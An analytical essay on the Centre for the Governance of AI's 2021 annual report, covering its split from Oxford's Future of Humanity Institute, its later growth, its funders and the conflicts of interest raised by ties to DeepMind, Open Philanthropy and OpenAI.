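# The Centre for the Governance of AI's 2021 annual report and its departure from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

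## The Centre, its first home at Oxford, and what the 2021 report contains

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a think tank that studies how governments and companies can manage advanced artificial intelligence. It developed inside universities and was a unit of the University of Oxford until 2021, when it left and became a nonprofit organisation. Its 2021 annual report is a short review of the year that opens with a note by Ben Garfinkel, the Acting Director. On 5 January 2022, GovAI posted the report on its blog and on the EA Forum, the online forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The report was the Centre's fourth annual report and the first since it left the university.

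The Centre works on AI governance, the study and design of the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. The field was young in 2021, and GovAI spent part of its effort on what its staff call field-building, which means bringing people, money and shared questions into a research area, for example through fellowships, conferences and prizes.

### From Yale to Oxford

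The Centre's first predecessor was the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which Allan Dafoe led at Yale University from 2016. The Governance of AI Program followed at Oxford in 2017, and the Centre succeeded both in 2018. GovAI gives this history in a footnote to its June 2021 announcement.

At Oxford the Centre belonged to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute on humanity's long-term prospects that opened in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom and closed in April 2024. FHI was part of the Faculty of Philosophy ("the Faculty"), which controlled its hiring and fundraising. People who studied Chinese technology policy or polled machine-learning researchers were therefore administratively part of a philosophy department. GovAI's report for 2020 still gave prospective colleagues a contact address ending in philosophy.ox.ac.uk.

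Sources give either 2016 or 2018 as the Centre's founding year, and both are defensible. In its June 2021 announcement, GovAI used 2018, the year the Centre took its present form, and treated the earlier groups as predecessors. The EA Forum wiki entry, *Centre for the Governance of AI*, also gives 2018. On its current website, GovAI counts from the founding of the Yale group in 2016 and says it became an academic centre at Oxford in 2018. Garfinkel, a founding member of the Yale group, was already counting from 2016 in January 2022, when he wrote that he had become Acting Director after five years within the organisation. That would be impossible if it had begun in 2018.

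### Three dates in 2021 and 2022

In June 2021, GovAI announced on the EA Forum that it was leaving Oxford to become an independent nonprofit, after Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at the AI company DeepMind. The new organisation's founders were still setting it up, forming a board and raising money, and its website was a placeholder. GovAI named five FHI people who would probably be closely involved if the university approved: Toby Ord, Garfinkel, Alexis Carlier, Toby Shevlane and Anne le Roux. Dafoe was to stay on as a co-leader.

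GovAI announced its relaunch on Twitter on 28 October, in a message that began with "today", but the longer post on the blog and the EA Forum is dated 29 October. The annual report followed about ten weeks later.

The EA Forum wiki dates the Centre's independence to June 2021, but GovAI only announced the move that month and described it as still under way. Even after October, GovAI was not yet a charity in its own right. It operated under the fiscal sponsorship of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that supports the effective altruism movement. Under this arrangement, the sponsor held GovAI's money and was legally responsible for the project. On its conflicts of interest page, GovAI described the sponsorship as a temporary way to operate while it finished becoming a registered charity.

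In its relaunch post, GovAI gave an Oxford address in the same building as FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Garfinkel was still a research fellow at FHI and the head of its AI governance team while he led the new nonprofit. The Centre's employer, rules and bank account changed in 2021, but its people and building were mostly the same.

### Who worked there

Garfinkel thanks three colleagues for managing the move: Markus Anderljung, Head of Policy; Carlier, Head of Strategy; and le Roux, Head of Operations. The note lists Dafoe as President and introduces a new advisory board of five: Dafoe himself; Ord, a philosopher at FHI; Helen Toner, who worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington; Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy; and Tasha McCauley, who came from the technology business.

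For the rest of the team a reader has to go back to the relaunch post of October, where GovAI named a core team of ten, counting Garfinkel and Dafoe. Besides Anderljung, Carlier and le Roux (then still "Operations Manager") it consisted of:

- Joslyn Barnhart, Applied Research Lead
- Noemi Dreksler, Survey Researcher
- Anton Korinek, Economics of AI Lead
- Robert Trager, Strategic Modelling Team Lead
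- Eoghan Stafford, Strategic Modelling Researcher

Shevlane was about to join as a research fellow. Another 18 people were affiliates, most of them with jobs elsewhere. Dafoe's role had also changed since June, when he was described as a co-leader. As President, he now advised the organisation and worked on research projects, while Garfinkel led it.

### The report, part by part

Garfinkel's note is a little over a page long and mostly about the organisation. He calls managing the transition the "key priority" of the year and writes that, over several months, the staff completed the departure, arranged the fiscal sponsorship, revised the management structure, built a new website and raised $3.8 million. He expects leaving Oxford to give the Centre more flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and programmes. He singles out one paper, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Dafoe and others,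 on building AI systems that can cooperate and help people to cooperate. He writes that it led to the creation of a $15 million foundation for the study of cooperative intelligence. He ends by thanking the funders, the Centre for Effective Altruism, FHI and Oxford, and everyone who had chosen a career in AI governance.

The longest part of the report is a list of 24 publications in seven groups. GovAI wrote summaries for the 16 that came from projects it had led or had a first author from its team. The other eight, to which a team member contributed, are listed with only their titles and authors' names.

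| Group | Entries | With a summary | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political science and international relations | 7 | 5 | Great-power competition, China, bargaining in crises |
| Survey work | 2 | 2 | AI researchers' opinions and migration preferences |
| Economics of AI | 4 | 2 | Growth, wages, inequality, developing countries |
| Law and policy | 6 | 4 | US government powers over AI, ethics rules at a conference, extreme risks in the UK |
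| Cooperative AI | 2 | 1 | AI and problems of cooperation |
| History | 1 | 1 | Plans to control nuclear weapons, 1944 to 1951 |
| Computer science and other technologies | 2 | 1 | Cryptography, a test of text classification |
| Total | 24 | 16 | |

Eight of the 24 publications appeared in journals, including *Science*, *Nature* (a comment piece) and *Security Studies*. Five were preprints, which authors circulate before a journal has accepted them, and three were reports that GovAI published itself. The remaining eight were conference papers, working papers and contributions to other organisations' reports. Dafoe, whose new job led to the departure, is an author of 13 of the 24.

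Four of the 24 works were already in the previous year's report, three as forthcoming articles and one as a working paper by an affiliate. The working paper is a guide to economic growth under advanced AI by Philip Trammell and Korinek. Korinek was an affiliate in 2020 and a team lead by October 2021, which may be why the paper moved to the main list. A short chapter on new institutions for AI governance is dated June 2020, but it comes from a volume reviewing the whole of 2020, so the year is probably a mistake for 2021. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the one paper that Garfinkel picks out, is not among the 24. It dates from 2020 and came first in that year's list; the 2021 list includes a *Nature* comment that builds on it.

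A second, shorter list has seven publications by the Centre's affiliates, including a research agenda for legal scholars, a book by the historian Waqar Zaidi on internationalism and technology, and a paper on the capabilities and social effects of large language models. The two lists do not strictly separate staff from affiliates. The relaunch post listed Jeffrey Ding, who studies China's technology policy, as an affiliate, yet all four of his papers are in the main list, including two he wrote alone. Counting entries therefore does not show exactly how much the Centre's own staff produced in 2021.

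The report then lists four public seminars, three of them on work and inequality. David Autor, Ioana Marinescu and Katya Klinova discussed the future of jobs; the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz and Korinek discussed AI and inequality; and Stephanie Bell and Klinova discussed designing AI that benefits workers. In the fourth, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and the political theorist Hélène Landemore discussed digital tools for democracy.

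The last list has ten other pieces of public work. One is an online course by Korinek on the economics of AI. Three are EA Forum posts: a survey on scenarios for existential risk from AI, a set of research ideas, and Garfinkel's essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* The other six are talks, panel discussions, a video and a podcast.

The plans for 2022 appear in Garfinkel's note and the section on events. The first priority was to grow the team and improve its management, and the Centre was looking for a chief of staff and research fellows. Garfinkel also hoped to organise an annual conference for the field, offer research prizes and do more to connect research with policy. The first conference was due in the autumn. GovAI had arranged spring seminars with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Paul Scharre, a specialist in military AI; and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, which was one of the Centre's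 funders.

### What a reader will not find

The report gives no reason for the spin-out. Garfinkel describes the departure and its advantages but does not mention DeepMind, although GovAI had openly explained DeepMind's connection to the spin-out in June and repeated in October that Dafoe worked there. Forum regulars would have known this, but someone who came to the Centre through the annual report would learn that Dafoe, its founder, "shifted into the role of President" and not that he worked at DeepMind.

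The report also has no budget. It gives a fundraising total of $3.8 million for "the coming years", but not the number of years, and it has no figures for spending, salaries or reserves. It names the funders but not the amounts they gave. Open Philanthropy has separately published a grant to the Centre of $2,537,600 over two years, paid through the Centre for Effective Altruism. Fiscal sponsorship probably explains some of the missing detail, since a sponsored project's money sits in its sponsor's accounts.

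It is more surprising that the annual report leaves out the fellowships, an obvious example of the field-building GovAI planned to expand. In October GovAI had counted a twice-yearly fellowship programme for junior researchers among its core activities, and applications for the next summer were open. The report doesn't say how many fellows came in 2021 or what they did afterwards.

The $15 million foundation is nearly the only result in the January report. GovAI gives no figures for citations, readers or seminar audiences, and names no government that took its advice. The policy work it describes consists of publications and intentions. These gaps matter more because GovAI had said in its relaunch post that it would spend about two years experimenting and might stop activities if it was not convinced of their impact. The report does not show which activities were meeting that standard.

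Some of these gaps were already in the 2020 report, and others were new. Dafoe's introduction to the 2020 report lists nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators, and counts two major reports, 15 academic publications, a syllabus and five opinion pieces or blog posts for the year. The 2021 report has no headcount or totals. The 2020 report also includes some signs of the Centre's reach. A guide to writing ethics statements for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had drawn more than 14,000 views, and the Centre's proposal that AI companies promise to give away part of any enormous future profits had inspired a project at the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed nonprofit. The 2020 report includes a submission to a European Commission consultation on AI, and the 2021 lists have no equivalent. Neither report includes a budget or a systematic attempt to measure impact.

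The lists in the 2021 report give only authors' names, whereas the 2020 report also printed employers next to many of them. The 2020 entry for *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, for example, showed that six of its eight authors worked at DeepMind.

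## Why the Centre left Oxford, and whether leaving helped

The annual report gives no reason for the departure. In June 2021, GovAI attributed it to Dafoe's new job. Anders Sandberg, one of FHI's first researchers, who was still there at the time, wrote in 2024 that GovAI had left to get away from Oxford's bureaucracy.

### Dafoe's new job

GovAI briefly explained the move in its June announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*. The university had told GovAI that Dafoe couldn't combine the DeepMind job with his post at Oxford, and that the Centre's status as an Oxford research centre depended on such a dual appointment. GovAI wrote that it had chosen to become a nonprofit "in response to these constraints".

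Several things support this account. GovAI published it while the move was under way, and it is specific enough that the university could have contradicted it. It explains why the Centre left in 2021 and not two years earlier or later. It was also awkward to admit, and a made-up reason would probably have raised fewer questions. One commenter asked how a co-leader employed by DeepMind would affect the Centre's research on regulating AI companies.

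But GovAI didn't explain why the status of a research centre depended on one person's contract. Garfinkel already worked at FHI and was running the new nonprofit within months, so it isn't obvious why he couldn't have run the Centre at Oxford. GovAI also had a reason to be tactful, because the FHI employees it hoped to involve still needed the university's approval.

### The Faculty's restrictions

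In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024) writes that GovAI left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Philosophy Faculty administration", and elsewhere blames "the strictures of university bureaucracy". He doesn't mention DeepMind in either passage.

He has a fair amount of evidence that the restrictions were real. The Faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising starting in 2020. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Tom Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020, about half a year before GovAI's announcement, and adds that FHI could occasionally negotiate an exception. GovAI was FHI's largest team when it left, so the hiring freeze mattered a good deal to it.

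Money was not the obstacle, since Open Philanthropy had given FHI £13.3 million in 2018, at the time the largest donation in the Faculty's history. According to Sandberg, a large part of it stayed unspent, at first because the Faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and later because of the freeze. He doesn't say how much.

Ough's best-known example is a small grant that the funder and the university had both approved. FHI's staff still had to read and write 308 emails before they could spend the money, and one of the institute's administrators jokingly defined that number of emails as a unit of work called "the Oxford". This is a single case, probably remembered because it was so bad. Another of Ough's examples had clearer consequences. Early in the pandemic, an FHI researcher, Jan Kulveit, led a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19, and a philanthropic funder offered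 to pay to extend it to the whole world. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers, and the extension never happened.

Sandberg may not be a reliable source on GovAI's motives. He warns at the start that his history "will not be unbiased, nor complete". He was not on GovAI's team, and he was writing three years later about an institute that Oxford had just closed. The sentence about the freeze in the Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI) closing statement is word for word the same as Sandberg's, so it isn't independent confirmation. Ough did his own interviews, and every former FHI employee he spoke to believed that the freeze and other measures were meant to throttle the institute's work. But they were all on the same side of the dispute, and the magazine that published his article receives money from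 Open Philanthropy, FHI's biggest donor.

### Oxford's side of the quarrel

The university has said very little. When Ough sent it detailed questions, it replied with the statement it had issued when FHI closed. In that statement, the university said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research", had decided to close the institute, and recognised FHI's contribution to the field. It did not mention the freeze or GovAI. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the Faculty in 2018, declined to comment. Several FHI employees told Ough that relations got worse after Timpson arrived.

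Bostrom, FHI's director, did report one reason from the university, that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. That fits with Sandberg's remark that the Faculty had too few administrators. A philosophy department was trying to run an institute that had grown larger than itself and employed mostly non-philosophers. Those conditions are enough to explain a freeze, even if there was also some hostility.

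FHI also made trouble for itself. Its staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty kept paying the monthly bill. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote on the EA Forum that in his time the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". At one point FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which annoyed Oxford.

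The most serious criticism came from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed FHI's programme for young researchers and resigned in August 2021, two months after GovAI announced its departure. In his resignation letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that the institute had suffered for it. Ough also points out that the Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventionally academic body in the same Faculty, outlived FHI. So the Faculty could tolerate an institute that studied very large questions, at least for some years, and the restrictions on FHI resulted partly from how the two sides had treated each other.

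### Trigger and motive

GovAI's account is almost entirely compatible with Sandberg's. In the same announcement, GovAI wrote that it had previously considered the benefits of a nonprofit, "particularly due to much lower administrative overhead" and the chance to do more. Dissatisfaction with Oxford's administration therefore came before the immediate cause of the move. GovAI added that most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

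This supports Sandberg less than it first appears to. GovAI had considered a nonprofit "to support the longtermist AI governance community", meaning researchers who care most about AI's effects on the far future. Such a body could have existed alongside a centre at Oxford, and GovAI did not write that it had been planning to leave.

FHI's own history also suggests that the restrictions alone were not enough to make a group leave. The whole institute was under the same freeze, and its senior staff talked about moving out of the university, but they valued the connection with Oxford and never did. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. GovAI, which did leave, had the same complaints, but its director was also going to DeepMind.

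The freeze may also explain the gap in GovAI's account. A university can normally replace a director who leaves, but in the spring of 2021 FHI would have needed an exception from the Faculty to hire anyone senior, and exceptions were hard to get. Refusing a dual appointment would therefore have done much more damage than usual. This is only a guess, since GovAI didn't mention the freeze, but it would connect the two accounts.

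Most likely, Dafoe's job determined when the Centre left, and years of Oxford administration made a nonprofit more attractive than finding a way to stay. GovAI's account is a better guide than Sandberg's because it includes both factors. Sandberg's two passages don't connect the departure to a job at an AI company.

### What became of the plans for 2022

Garfinkel's claim that leaving gave GovAI more flexibility is easiest to believe for hiring and fundraising, which the Faculty had frozen. By January 2022, GovAI had raised its $3.8 million and was advertising jobs. A better test is whether it later did what it said the flexibility was for.

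GovAI found its chief of staff, Georg Arndt, a former project manager at FHI. He was in the post by the summer of 2023, when he also took charge of operations, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024). By May 2024, Jonas Schuett, who works on risk management, and Sam Manning, who studies the effects of automation on jobs, had joined as senior research fellows. GovAI had also set up one-year visiting posts called research scholarships and filled 13 of them from the start of 2023. FHI had run a similar two-year scheme at Oxford until the freeze stopped it from taking new people, so the scholarships are the most direct example of GovAI doing something it could not have done within the university.

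The plans for the wider field went less well. The reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025 mention neither research prizes nor the annual conference that was due to start in autumn 2022. The nearest thing was a conference in November 2024, which GovAI organised with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes an event with about 100 attendees and 51 papers, all on the safety commitments of AI companies.

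GovAI has not explained what happened to either idea. It had always meant to drop activities it found unconvincing, so giving up on prizes isn't necessarily a failure. It put its field-building effort into fellowships instead.

### Growth after the move

The fellowships last three months. Each fellow does a supervised research project, attends seminars and meets people who work in the field. An early cohort had four people. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and the two reports before it give these figures:

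| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 12 | 24 | 36 | 81 |
| Applications for fellowships | no figure | 670 | 9,700 | 18,000 |
| Full-time staff at the end of the year | no figure | about 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Spending | no figure | $3.9 million | $6.1 million | $11.9 million |

The staff figures include visiting researchers. For 2025, the body of GovAI's report gives 81 fellows, but Garfinkel's introduction gives 74. By November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page listed 60 people, including visiting scholars. Only four of the ten core members from October 2021 were still listed: Garfinkel, Anderljung, Dreksler and Trager.

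In April 2025 GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in central London, to be nearer to policymakers and a larger pool of recruits. It held its first fellowship in Washington that October and planned a permanent office there for 2026.

GovAI's usefulness is harder to measure than its size. GovAI reports that about 60% of its former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. In an earlier survey, the average respondent thought the fellowship had sped up their career by a year and raised their future impact by 50%. Fellows who have just enjoyed a three-month programme are not well placed to judge its effect, and many of them would have entered the field anyway. There is no comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

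The hope of lower overhead is harder to confirm. GovAI spent $3.9 million in 2023, of which $1.1 million, more than a quarter, went to overheads. In 2024 it left its fiscal sponsor, by then called Effective Ventures, and more than doubled its operations team, partly to take over work the sponsor had been doing. Of the 60 people on the team page in November 2026, 19 have titles in operations, hiring, personnel, law or executive support. GovAI may well get more for this money than it got from Oxford, since its administrators answer to its own director and releasing a grant presumably no longer takes 308 emails. But GovAI now pays for its own administration, including payroll.

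### What would have happened at Oxford

FHI, the obvious comparison, had around 40 staff just before the pandemic, the number GovAI reached at the end of 2025. By June 2022, a year after GovAI's announcement, FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and on 16 April 2024 the university closed the institute. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, told Ough that he heard the news from an IT worker who had come for his computer.

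If GovAI had stayed in the Faculty, it would have gone through the freeze and could have lost its contracts in late 2023, when Britain was hosting the first global AI Safety Summit and governments were looking for advice. This is the strongest evidence that leaving helped.

The comparison is imperfect, however, because FHI had problems that GovAI might not have shared. In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had written in 1996, and the university suspended him while it investigated. It cleared him that August, and told him that the email had played no part in the closure. GovAI's exit also helped shrink FHI by removing its largest team. If that team had stayed, FHI might have had more influence with the university, or the two might both have closed.

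A more general objection is that nearly everyone in AI governance did well after 2022. The 2023 summit, new American and European rules and the attention that followed ChatGPT created a demand for experts that did not depend on who employed GovAI's staff. Fellowship applications rose more than fourteenfold between 2023 and 2024, by which time the Centre had been out of Oxford for over two years. Most of its growth in staff and spending also came after that point. If leaving had been the main cause, one would expect a sharper rise in 2022.

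Demand can't fully explain GovAI's growth either, because an organisation has to be able to respond to it. FHI had famous researchers and a large grant but could not hire freely. GovAI could, and its limit was its own capacity. It gave fellowships to roughly one applicant in 28 in 2023 and only one in 220 in 2025, although the number of places had more than tripled. The boom in the field probably accounts for most of GovAI's growth, but leaving the Faculty made that growth possible.

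Whether the Centre had to leave the university is less certain. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Toner is now interim executive director, is part of Georgetown University. Oxford has an AI Governance Initiative at the Oxford Martin School, the interdisciplinary school that first funded FHI. Trager directs the initiative while also leading GovAI's work on international governance, and Ord moved there after FHI closed. Another part of Oxford might therefore have suited the Centre in 2021, but moving would not have been easy. FHI tried to transfer to the Faculty of Physics and failed, and its staff suspected the philosophers of blocking the move.

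## How independent the Centre was after it left

GovAI writes on its website that it became "an independent non-profit in 2021", but in its annual report for 2025 it called that year its "first full year as an independent organization". Both descriptions are defensible, because Oxford lost its authority over GovAI in 2021 but another charity had legal control of it until November 2024. One foundation still provides much of GovAI's money, and a DeepMind employee was among its advisers until 2024.

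### The university

GovAI's independence from Oxford came first and was the most complete, since the Faculty lost its control over hiring and fundraising.

The remaining ties were personal. Garfinkel and one of his five advisers, Ord, still worked at FHI, which was in the same building as the Centre. This gave Oxford some power to slow the Centre down. Oxford seems less likely to have biased the research, because a university has no obvious stake in how strictly governments regulate AI companies.

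FHI's closure in 2024 and GovAI's move to London in 2025 loosened these ties, but some newer ones exist. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists Garfinkel as a postdoctoral researcher, alongside Trager and Ord.

### The sponsor

GovAI called its fiscal sponsorship temporary in October 2021, and the sponsorship lasted three years. GovAI acknowledged in its conflict-of-interest policy that the sponsor's trustees had authority over it during this time. Its own advisory board would take over that authority once GovAI became fully independent. Until then, GovAI committed to following the board's recommendations, "although they are not yet binding".

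The trustees seem to have used their authority lightly. According to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), they delegated daily operations to a chief executive and the director of each project. (Effective Ventures is the sponsor's later name; "Centre for Effective Altruism" is now the name of one of its projects.) The report's section on GovAI covers fellowships, citations and publications, and mentions no intervention in the research. One trustee, McCauley, was also on GovAI's advisory board, which, unlike the trustees, had no legal power over the Centre. She resigned as a trustee in March 2024.

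The sponsor's legal and financial problems were a bigger issue for GovAI than its opinions. One of its donors was the charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into the sponsor the next month, and the sponsor agreed to pay £3.34 million to the FTX bankruptcy estate. The sponsor, GovAI's legal home, was under investigation for a year and a half, until the Commission concluded in May 2024 that its trustees had acted diligently and met their legal duties.

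In November 2023, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) decided to spin off all its projects and eventually close down, so GovAI could no longer put off its own separation. GovAI's British company was formed on 7 August 2024, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for Centre for the Governance of AI*. GovAI finished separating from Effective Ventures on 15 November.

The new parent organisation is a US charity with 501(c)(3) tax status, and it wholly controls the British company. GovAI's 2024 report lists Ord and two employees, Anderljung and the operations manager, Paul Harding, as the British subsidiary's directors. The advisory board became the formal board of directors in the same year, so it had no binding authority over the Centre until about three years after the relaunch.

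### The donors

GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021. In the annual report, Garfinkel thanked Open Philanthropy, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, the Long-Term Future Fund and two donors who gave through intermediaries: Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who used the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and an unnamed donor who used Effective Giving. The Long-Term Future Fund was part of EA Funds, a project of the charity that sponsored GovAI, so the sponsor was in effect also a small donor.

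How much of the $3.8 million came from Open Philanthropy depends on when it made its grant of $2,537,600. Open Philanthropy left the award date blank on the grant's page and wrote only that the grant followed one from May 2020. But on the page for a later grant, it refers to its "December 2021 support". Its full list of grants has only two others that seem to fall between 2020 and 2023, for $50,532 and $19,200, so the December grant was very probably the one for $2,537,600.

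That would put the grant a few weeks before the annual report. If GovAI counted the whole grant in its total, one foundation provided two-thirds of the money. GovAI never published a breakdown, so the exact share is uncertain, but it acknowledges in its policy that Open Philanthropy has provided most of its funding.

Open Philanthropy also employed Cotra, one of the Centre's five advisers. There is no evidence that the foundation used her role as an adviser to change any of the Centre's research, and a funder that wants a field to exist may leave the details to its grantees. But a centre that gets two-thirds of its income from one funder has to consider what work that funder will want to keep funding.

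This dependence has lasted. Open Philanthropy's grants to GovAI from late 2021 to February 2025 total about $12.5 million. Good Ventures' *GovAI* (2025) records another $2.8 million in June 2025. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, is Open Philanthropy's main source of money. The 2025 grants with published amounts total $6.2 million, just over half of what GovAI spent that year, although some of the money may have been for later years. In its 2024 report, GovAI acknowledged that it relied on a small number of donors and said it planned to hire a professional fundraiser to find more.

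### The donor who wanted to be anonymous

The original version of the annual report named one more donor. On the EA Forum, a user called ofer had found very little about that organisation and asked for more information, pointing out that the list of funders on GovAI's conflict-of-interest page might be out of date. GovAI replied that the grant letter had left out the donor's wish to be anonymous, and that it had now removed the name from the report, where "a donor through Effective Giving" presumably replaced it. It confirmed that the donor was a nonprofit "with funding from outside the AI industry". The user then removed the name from the question too.

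The reply is reassuring about where the donor's money came from, but readers have to trust GovAI on this. It also doesn't cover what the donor might own. Several of GovAI's named donors were not companies but had a financial interest in an AI company. In May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Tallinn. Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also invested. Tallinn and the Center invested again in Anthropic's next round.

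GovAI's funding rules don't cover this. Its policy in 2021 was that it did "not currently accept funding from private companies". In the thread under the June announcement, ofer asked whether "private" included companies listed on the stock market, and suggested ruling out future corporate money too, because even the prospect of a donation can influence people. The later wording is "for-profit organisations", which includes listed companies, but it keeps "currently" and so doesn't rule out corporate money in future.

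GovAI also promises to refuse donations that it believes might compromise its independence. This leaves the judgement to the people who need the money, as ofer pointed out, and ofer suggested that the whole board should have to approve any donation from outside effective altruism. That rule would not have covered Anthropic's investors, who were inside the movement or close to it. Their shares don't prove that they wanted weak regulation, since someone who pays for research on governing AI may well accept rules that make an investment less valuable. But the shares do show that a philanthropic donor may not be independent of the AI industry.

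### The objection to a co-leader from DeepMind

When GovAI announced in June 2021 that Dafoe would stay on as a co-leader, ofer raised the most serious objection to the new arrangement. It went roughly like this:

1. GovAI studies the regulation of AI companies. Its research agenda asked when the state should step in, and which legal tools it could use to control these companies or close them down.
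2. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns DeepMind, and regulation of AI can affect Alphabet's share price.
3. Alphabet is legally obliged to try to maximise that price.
4. An employee of DeepMind would help to lead GovAI.
5. GovAI would therefore have a severe conflict of interest in anything it did, "or avoids doing", about regulating AI companies.

The third step was wrong, or at least much too strong. Within 90 minutes, ofer had crossed out the word "legally", and in January 2022 ofer retracted the whole claim. In a follow-up comment, ofer estimated that Alphabet's two founders had at most about 27% of the votes, and concluded that it was an open question how far the company could be treated as maximising its share price. The comment also included a quotation from Alphabet's guidelines, which require its senior vice presidents to own at least $6 million of its shares so that their interests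 match those of other shareholders.

The objection still holds without the third step. DeepMind paid Dafoe's salary and could promote or dismiss him, and strict regulation could harm DeepMind. That is enough to create a conflict of interest, whatever Alphabet's directors legally owe their shareholders and however honest Dafoe is. The retraction only weakens the idea that Alphabet would have been obliged to put pressure on him.

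Anderljung, answering for GovAI, agreed that the issue was important. He wrote that the Centre would continue to study regulation but had not yet decided how to manage conflicts of interest. He expected a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia. People with a clear conflict in a decision would withdraw from it. He also pointed out that most of GovAI's collaborators would have other employers and that GovAI would not manage them closely.

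He added that GovAI's policy work had been "fairly (small c) conservative" and had seldom taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that GovAI was already promoting a company's interests. But ofer also worried about what GovAI might avoid doing, and a centre that rarely calls for regulation poses little threat to the companies that regulation would affect. GovAI's caution could come from scholarly habits or from a wish not to offend, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

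Collaborators' outside jobs limit how much GovAI's leaders can influence them, but these jobs may also make GovAI less independent, because some are at AI companies. Of the 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows whom GovAI listed in November 2026, four worked at Google DeepMind (formerly DeepMind). One of them, Barnhart, had been on GovAI's core team in 2021.

### A ranking of AI companies

By the relaunch, GovAI had turned Anderljung's ideas into the policy on its website. Under the policy, anyone with a moderate or strong conflict of interest will be asked to withdraw from the decision. Someone with a strong conflict will also be asked not to offer opinions or anything else that could bias it. The second rule improves on ordinary recusal, since a founder's opinion can settle a question even when he has no vote. But the policy doesn't define "moderate" or "strong", or specify who decides which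 one applies.

Anderljung had given a published ranking of how responsible various AI companies were as an example of when recusal would be needed. If a GovAI researcher had written one in 2022, Dafoe would clearly have had a strong conflict, so he could neither have voted on publishing it nor commented on the draft. Garfinkel had the final say and no job at an AI company, so he could have approved it. But he would still have been grading the employer of Dafoe, GovAI's founder and President, and the policy has no rule about loyalty to a colleague.

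Garfinkel would have had trouble getting the advisory board's opinion if he had wanted it. OpenAI (2021) announced on 8 September, seven weeks before the relaunch, that Toner was joining its board of directors. McCauley sat on the same board, and both left when Sam Altman returned as chief executive in November 2023, as Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* recounts. A seat on that board is not the same as a job at the company, but OpenAI would have been near the top of any such list. If Dafoe, Toner and McCauley had withdrawn, only Cotra and Ord would have been left. GovAI's board met Anderljung's test of having no majority from industry, but most of its members would still have had to withdraw in his example.

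Recusal works much less well for the choice of research topics. Read literally, the policy covers this choice, because it applies to "decisions". But if a researcher never proposes a ranking because it would be awkward, there is no decision for anyone to withdraw from. And if GovAI had applied the rule strictly to every project on regulating AI companies, Dafoe would have had to stay out of a large part of the Centre's work, although such work was part of his job as President. GovAI has not published a list of recusals, which would show how strictly it applied the rule.

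Later work partly answers the question, by showing that the Centre's ties didn't stop it from examining AI companies' conduct. In 2024, GovAI researchers designed a rubric for assessing the companies' safety frameworks, which set out the risks a company considers unacceptable and how it will avoid them. This is close to Anderljung's example, although someone still has to apply a rubric and publish the marks. In 2025, GovAI researchers criticised company policies that allow weaker safeguards when a competitor has already released a similar model.

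However, GovAI has advised some of these companies on how to write their frameworks, and its former fellows have gone to work at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Advisers need access to the companies and young researchers may want jobs at them, but neither would count as a conflict under a policy that most naturally applies to people's current posts. On the other hand, companies make many of the important decisions about AI, and a centre that refused to deal with them would understand those decisions less well and have less influence on them.

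### Dafoe's role and the board today

Dafoe never became co-leader in the sense that ofer had feared. By October 2021 he was President and Garfinkel led the organisation. But Dafoe also sat on the advisory board, and GovAI's policy page describes him as the board's chair. GovAI had promised to follow the board's recommendations, so his title as President did not reflect his influence. Because GovAI was fiscally sponsored, the trustees of another charity held legal authority over it, which was an unplanned safeguard.

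Dafoe, a DeepMind employee, and Cotra, who worked for GovAI's main funder, left the advisory board in 2024, just as it gained binding legal powers. GovAI thanked both and gave no reason for their departure. Toner and McCauley had already left OpenAI's board by then. Dafoe is now a GovAI affiliate. The Oxford Martin School profile *Allan Dafoe* still lists him as a board member, but GovAI's 2024 report and current team page both contradict this.

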